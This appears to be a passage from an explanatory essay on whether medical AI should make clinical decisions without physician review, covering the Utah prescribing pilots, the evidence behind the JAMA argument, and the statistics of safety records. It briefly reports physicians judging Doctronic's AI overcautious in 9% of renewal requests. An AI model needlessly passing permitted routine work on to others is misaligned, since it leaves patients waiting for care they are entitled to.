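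Placing duties on hospitals does the most to make careful review possible, because hospitals set doctors' caseloads and choose how the AI fits into their work. A hospital that pays for both the doctor's time and the compensation would weigh the $100 check against the full $400 it saves, so it would have a financial reason to give doctors enough time. If the AI were wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the check would save $40, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on monitoring the AI and reviewing random samples of cases. Doctors could also use the hospital's error figures to help show that overriding the AI was reasonable.

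Insurance protects patients and doctors from ruinous costs, but a doctor who pays a flat premium and is covered for every error has no financial incentive to check the AI's output. Insurers could restore some incentive by charging less to hospitals that plant errors in doctors' ordinary work and show that the doctors catch them. New Zealand and Sweden compensate many injured patients without requiring proof that a doctor was at fault. This makes it easier for doctors to report an AI's mistakes openly, but it also weakens the threat of a lawsuit, so hospitals and regulators need other ways to make sure that doctors check.

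## Should AI decide alone in some parts of medicine?

In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors, including doctors who use AI. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI. Both could gain financially if regulators let AI treat patients unsupervised, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully but doesn't make their argument wrong.

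### The argument in *JAMA*

Emanuel and colleagues reason as follows:

- AI rivals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease.
- When AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who checks its work tends to make the results worse.
- AI should therefore handle some of this work without a doctor, and will probably be ready to do so in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

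They support the claim about the five tasks with direct comparisons. Physicians rated the history-taking of Google's AMIE favourably in 85% of simulated consultations, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system found the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at 19% lower cost. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

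The physicians in the Microsoft comparison had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so they had less help than almost any doctor in practice. Of these four studies, only the insulin trial treated real patients, and its task was unusually narrow. The AI adjusted the dose of one drug to reach a blood sugar target, and regular readings showed whether each change had worked.

Emanuel and colleagues base their claim that checking makes results worse on Vaccaro's 2024 meta-analysis and the review of 52 clinical studies. The averages in both support the claim. They attribute the effect to deskilling and to algorithm aversion, which is strongest among highly trained experts. They compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers. But a medical AI may lack information that the doctor has, a problem that doesn't arise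 in chess because the program has the full position.

The average result also may not hold for a particular task. Doctors improved on the AI in three of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. Most of the experiments behind the averages gave people the final decision on every answer. A doctor who could reject an AI's prescription only for a listed reason, such as an allergy missing from the record, would probably overturn far fewer correct prescriptions. The evidence is therefore stronger against a general veto than against a narrow one.

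The essay includes substantial caveats. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and current rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone on real patients. A few recent studies found that physicians matched or beat AI, for example in diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. LLMs can behave unpredictably when testers try to make them fail, and robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies by themselves. According to the passage that epocrates quotes, better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable".

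### Diagnosis and the practice of medicine

The AMA and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should support doctors' judgment without replacing it. In an interview with Owens, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, responded to the essay by saying that "simply performing a diagnostic test" isn't the practice of medicine. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, Whyte also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks.

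This objection is strongest when each task depends on the one before. Researchers usually test an AI on a single task and give it sound information, but a patient needs the whole sequence to go well. If an AI were right 95% of the time at each of five steps, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 77% of the time. A doctor who follows the patient throughout might notice at the fourth step an error made at the first. But a doctor who was right 90% of the time at each step, and caught no earlier errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time. Researchers therefore need to test whole episodes of care before anyone can say whether the AI or the doctor does better.

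Whyte's reply that a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine is also a bigger concession than it seems. If the reply is right, the need for doctors in medicine is no reason to make a doctor approve the test's result. Whyte asked Owens whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Few people would, but Emanuel and colleagues claim only that AI will be ready for some cognitive work. Renewing a stable patient's blood pressure prescription is a fairer test of their proposal.

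Patients also want human contact. The oncologist Vinay Prasad accepts this but doubts that a specialist always has to provide it, since a nurse or a general doctor could console a patient too.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* finds a reason for caution in medicine's decades of work on quality improvement, which traditionally judges care by its structure, processes and outcomes. Much of the evidence in the *JAMA* essay is about processes, such as whether a diagnosis was correct. At Penda Health, better notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients.

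### Choosing which risks a patient should bear

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two US physicians, argue that doctors would still have a role even if AI diagnosed perfectly. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their commentary, which appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October. Parsons has no financial interest in the subject, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines fit some patients badly because the patients have several illnesses or want something other than what the trials measured. A good doctor will then depart from the standard answer, and Parsons and Rodman argue that "someone must answer for that deviation".

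In an invented example, a blood thinner lowers a patient's yearly risk of a stroke from 4% to 1.5% and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1% to 3%. For every 100 such patients, the drug prevents 2.5 strokes and causes two serious bleeds a year. A patient who considers the two equally bad should take it, but one who considers a bleed one and a half times as bad as a stroke should refuse it. Both patients have the same diagnosis and face the same probabilities, so a more accurate diagnosis or prediction can't determine which choice is right for each of them.

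This argument supports human control over treatment much better than it supports a doctor's veto over diagnosis. Whether diabetes has damaged a patient's eyes doesn't depend on what the patient wants. If an AI is better at detecting the damage, and doctors' overrides make the diagnoses less accurate, holding someone accountable for the overrides doesn't help the patient.

Diagnosis involves a value judgment about how likely a disease must be before the system reports it, because lowering that threshold reduces missed cases and increases false alarms. But people can set the threshold, and take responsibility for it, before they use the system on any patients. Deciding whether to confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy is more like choosing a treatment, because a biopsy carries risks.

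Even for treatment, the patient could be the one who weighs the risks. Many patients will want a doctor's help, and some are too ill to choose, but that does not mean a doctor must approve every routine prescription. Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". This accountability may make clinicians more careful, but those who fear a lawsuit may also choose what is safest for themselves.

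Parsons and Rodman also hold that a clinician's ownership of a decision "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". By this standard, doctors who sign AI outputs without reading them don't own those decisions, so the argument doesn't support review in name only.

### Eye screening in primary care

In diabetic eye screening, AI already makes the diagnosis and a doctor handles treatment. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and early treatment can often prevent blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

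Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system at ten US primary care sites. Among 819 patients with usable results, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a system this accurate would find 87 of them, miss 13 and refer 84 people without it.

Those 13 misses would be hard to accept if every patient would otherwise have seen an eye specialist, but the clinic gains a great deal if many would have had no examination at all. The disease also usually progresses slowly enough for the next screening to find some of the patients the AI missed. The trial compared the AI with experts' readings of more detailed images. It shows that the AI met a fixed standard, but not whether a doctor's review would have improved its results.

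### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can also take over some treatment decisions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a professional regulator can agree to relax particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions. State and federal law technically bar AI from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

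Doctronic's system, which renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, has the longest record. The table covers its first five months, when a physician reviewed every case. The shares come from figures in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6% |
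| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 19% |
| Pass to a physician | Thought the AI overcautious | 9% |

When the AI recommended renewal, the physician agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Without the review, those patients would have received their drugs before anyone saw that information, though the requests don't prove that the AI was wrong. Doctronic's own data gave a higher agreement figure of more than 99%, which a state spokesperson shared with Axios for *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

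Doctronic also had a second physician review the disputed renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. That figure favors the AI because only the disputed cases got a second opinion. If a second physician had also reviewed the undisputed cases and disputed 5% of them, both physicians would have approved about 86% of the AI's renewals. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

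After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the programme. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and interactions and may adjust the dose. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). That is a good reason while physicians keep doing so, but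 the programme is meant to test whether renewals can go ahead without their approval.

Doctronic's founders argue that AI prescribing should be compared with patients going without medication because they can't get a timely renewal. In a response quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, they put US deaths from missed medication at 125,000 a year. Delay can do harm, and a fair test has to count that harm. But patients miss medication for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and the published results don't show how many patients would otherwise have gone without their drugs.

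The state has since tightened the rule for when Doctronic can move to lighter review. The rule originally required 250 prescriptions in total, an average of 1.3 for each drug on Doctronic's list. It now requires 250 for each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The list also no longer includes flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms.

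### New prescriptions for acne

The Nolla Health pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI assesses new complaints and starts treatment. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer questions about their health and upload photos of their face. The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as creams. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Some of these limits depend on patients answering truthfully.

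Bruce reports three stages:

- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
- From then until the 500th patient, physicians review each prescription after the AI has issued it.
- After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

The state's own description differs in some details. The state says two independent physicians must approve each early prescription, and it describes the last stage as monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions. To advance, the AI must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must not have missed any case it should have handed over. After a serious failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having physicians review everything.

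Every prescription in the Utah pilots has a physician's name on it, even when the physician has never seen the patient's request. This gives the patient someone to sue, and the companies must self-insure or buy insurance against the AI's errors. But nobody has reasoned about the individual case, so this isn't ownership in Parsons and Rodman's sense. The physicians and companies can still answer for the protocol, the list of drugs and the decision to let the system run.

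Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first faced. There are already signs of pressure to expand. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the service might one day accept patients as young as 13. Either change could be reasonable, but the existing safety record would come from a system that approved fewer renewals or from older patients.

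### What a clean record can rule out

A short run of patients without a serious error is weak evidence that serious errors are rare. If the true rate of serious errors is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Patients without a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
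|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 600 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

If no serious errors occur among Nolla's first 100 patients, the state can rule out only error rates above about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it can rule out rates above about 0.6%. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take more patients. An error that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500, rising to 95% for one that harmed one in 10,000.

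The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only 40%, finding none in 500 patients rules out only serious error rates above about 1.5%. If they notice 15.8%, the share of made-up statements that junior clinicians detected in the experiment with GPT-4o, it rules out only rates above about 3.8%.

Agreement rates from small samples are uncertain too. If physicians agreed with the AI on 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. Fadul says Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. A clean record on that many cases would be much stronger evidence, but only about patients and photographs like those in the test.

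These limits may be acceptable for acne creams. The likely harms are irritated skin and a delay in treating something else, and most patients would notice that the cream wasn't working. But 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that could stop someone's heart.

### The evidence needed to remove a check

A hospital doesn't have to prove an AI harmless before removing a doctor's check, since the check can also cause harm. Let e be the rate at which the AI makes serious errors and d the share of them that the reviewer catches. Let k be the rate at which the check itself causes serious harm, through wrong overrides, delays and time taken from other patients. If all these harms are equally bad, removing the check makes patients safer when:

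e × d < k

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of serious errors, and checking seriously harms one patient in 5,000. Removing the check would then reduce serious harm only if the AI's rate of serious errors were below one in 2,000, or 0.05%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 patients in a row without a serious error, 12 times as many as Nolla's physicians will have reviewed in full. Removing the check is easier to justify when reviewers catch fewer errors. If they caught only 10% of serious errors, the AI's rate would have to be below 0.2%, and about 1,500 patients would be enough.

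Hospitals can estimate d and k while the check is in place by having independent experts judge the cases where the AI and the physician disagreed and a sample of the cases where they agreed. Utah's approval stage already produces much of the data for this. Hospitals would also have to measure how long patients wait for review and what happens to them while they wait.

A trial could directly test whether AI can safely decide alone by randomly assigning patients to the AI with or without a doctor's approval. If 0.1% of patients suffer serious harm in both groups, the trial would need about 15,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase to 0.2% without approval, using the usual 95% confidence interval. A trial that large is feasible for prescription renewals across a large health system, but not for a rare disease.

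An AI can pass such a trial without explaining its answers. In *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out that doctors may use medicines such as aspirin without fully understanding how they work. They suggest judging an AI that can't explain its answers by whether its use benefits patients, though they accept that explanations help people investigate errors.

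The AI would have to hand over the cases it shouldn't decide, however good its average results were. Testers could check this by posing as pregnant patients, giving conflicting answers or uploading photographs of a different skin disease. Doctors would also have to agree on what counts as a right answer. They can agree on damage to the retina, and largely on a standard acne treatment, but not on the choice about the blood thinner, which depends on how the patient views the risks.

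Once physicians stop checking every prescription, random samples will miss most rare harms. If physicians read 10% of prescriptions, they have only a 10% chance of seeing any particular dangerous one. Following up with every patient would work better, especially if the company linked its records to later hospital visits. Nolla already checks on its patients every week, and these checks could reveal bad reactions that no physician would have predicted from the prescription.

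The hospital or company must also be able to restore physician review. At three minutes a case, a company whose AI handles 1,000 prescriptions a day would need seven physicians to review them all. Utah requires a pilot to return to full review after a serious failure, but this rule will protect patients only if those physicians are available and still know how to do the work. Otherwise, the company would have to stop issuing prescriptions until it found physicians who could.
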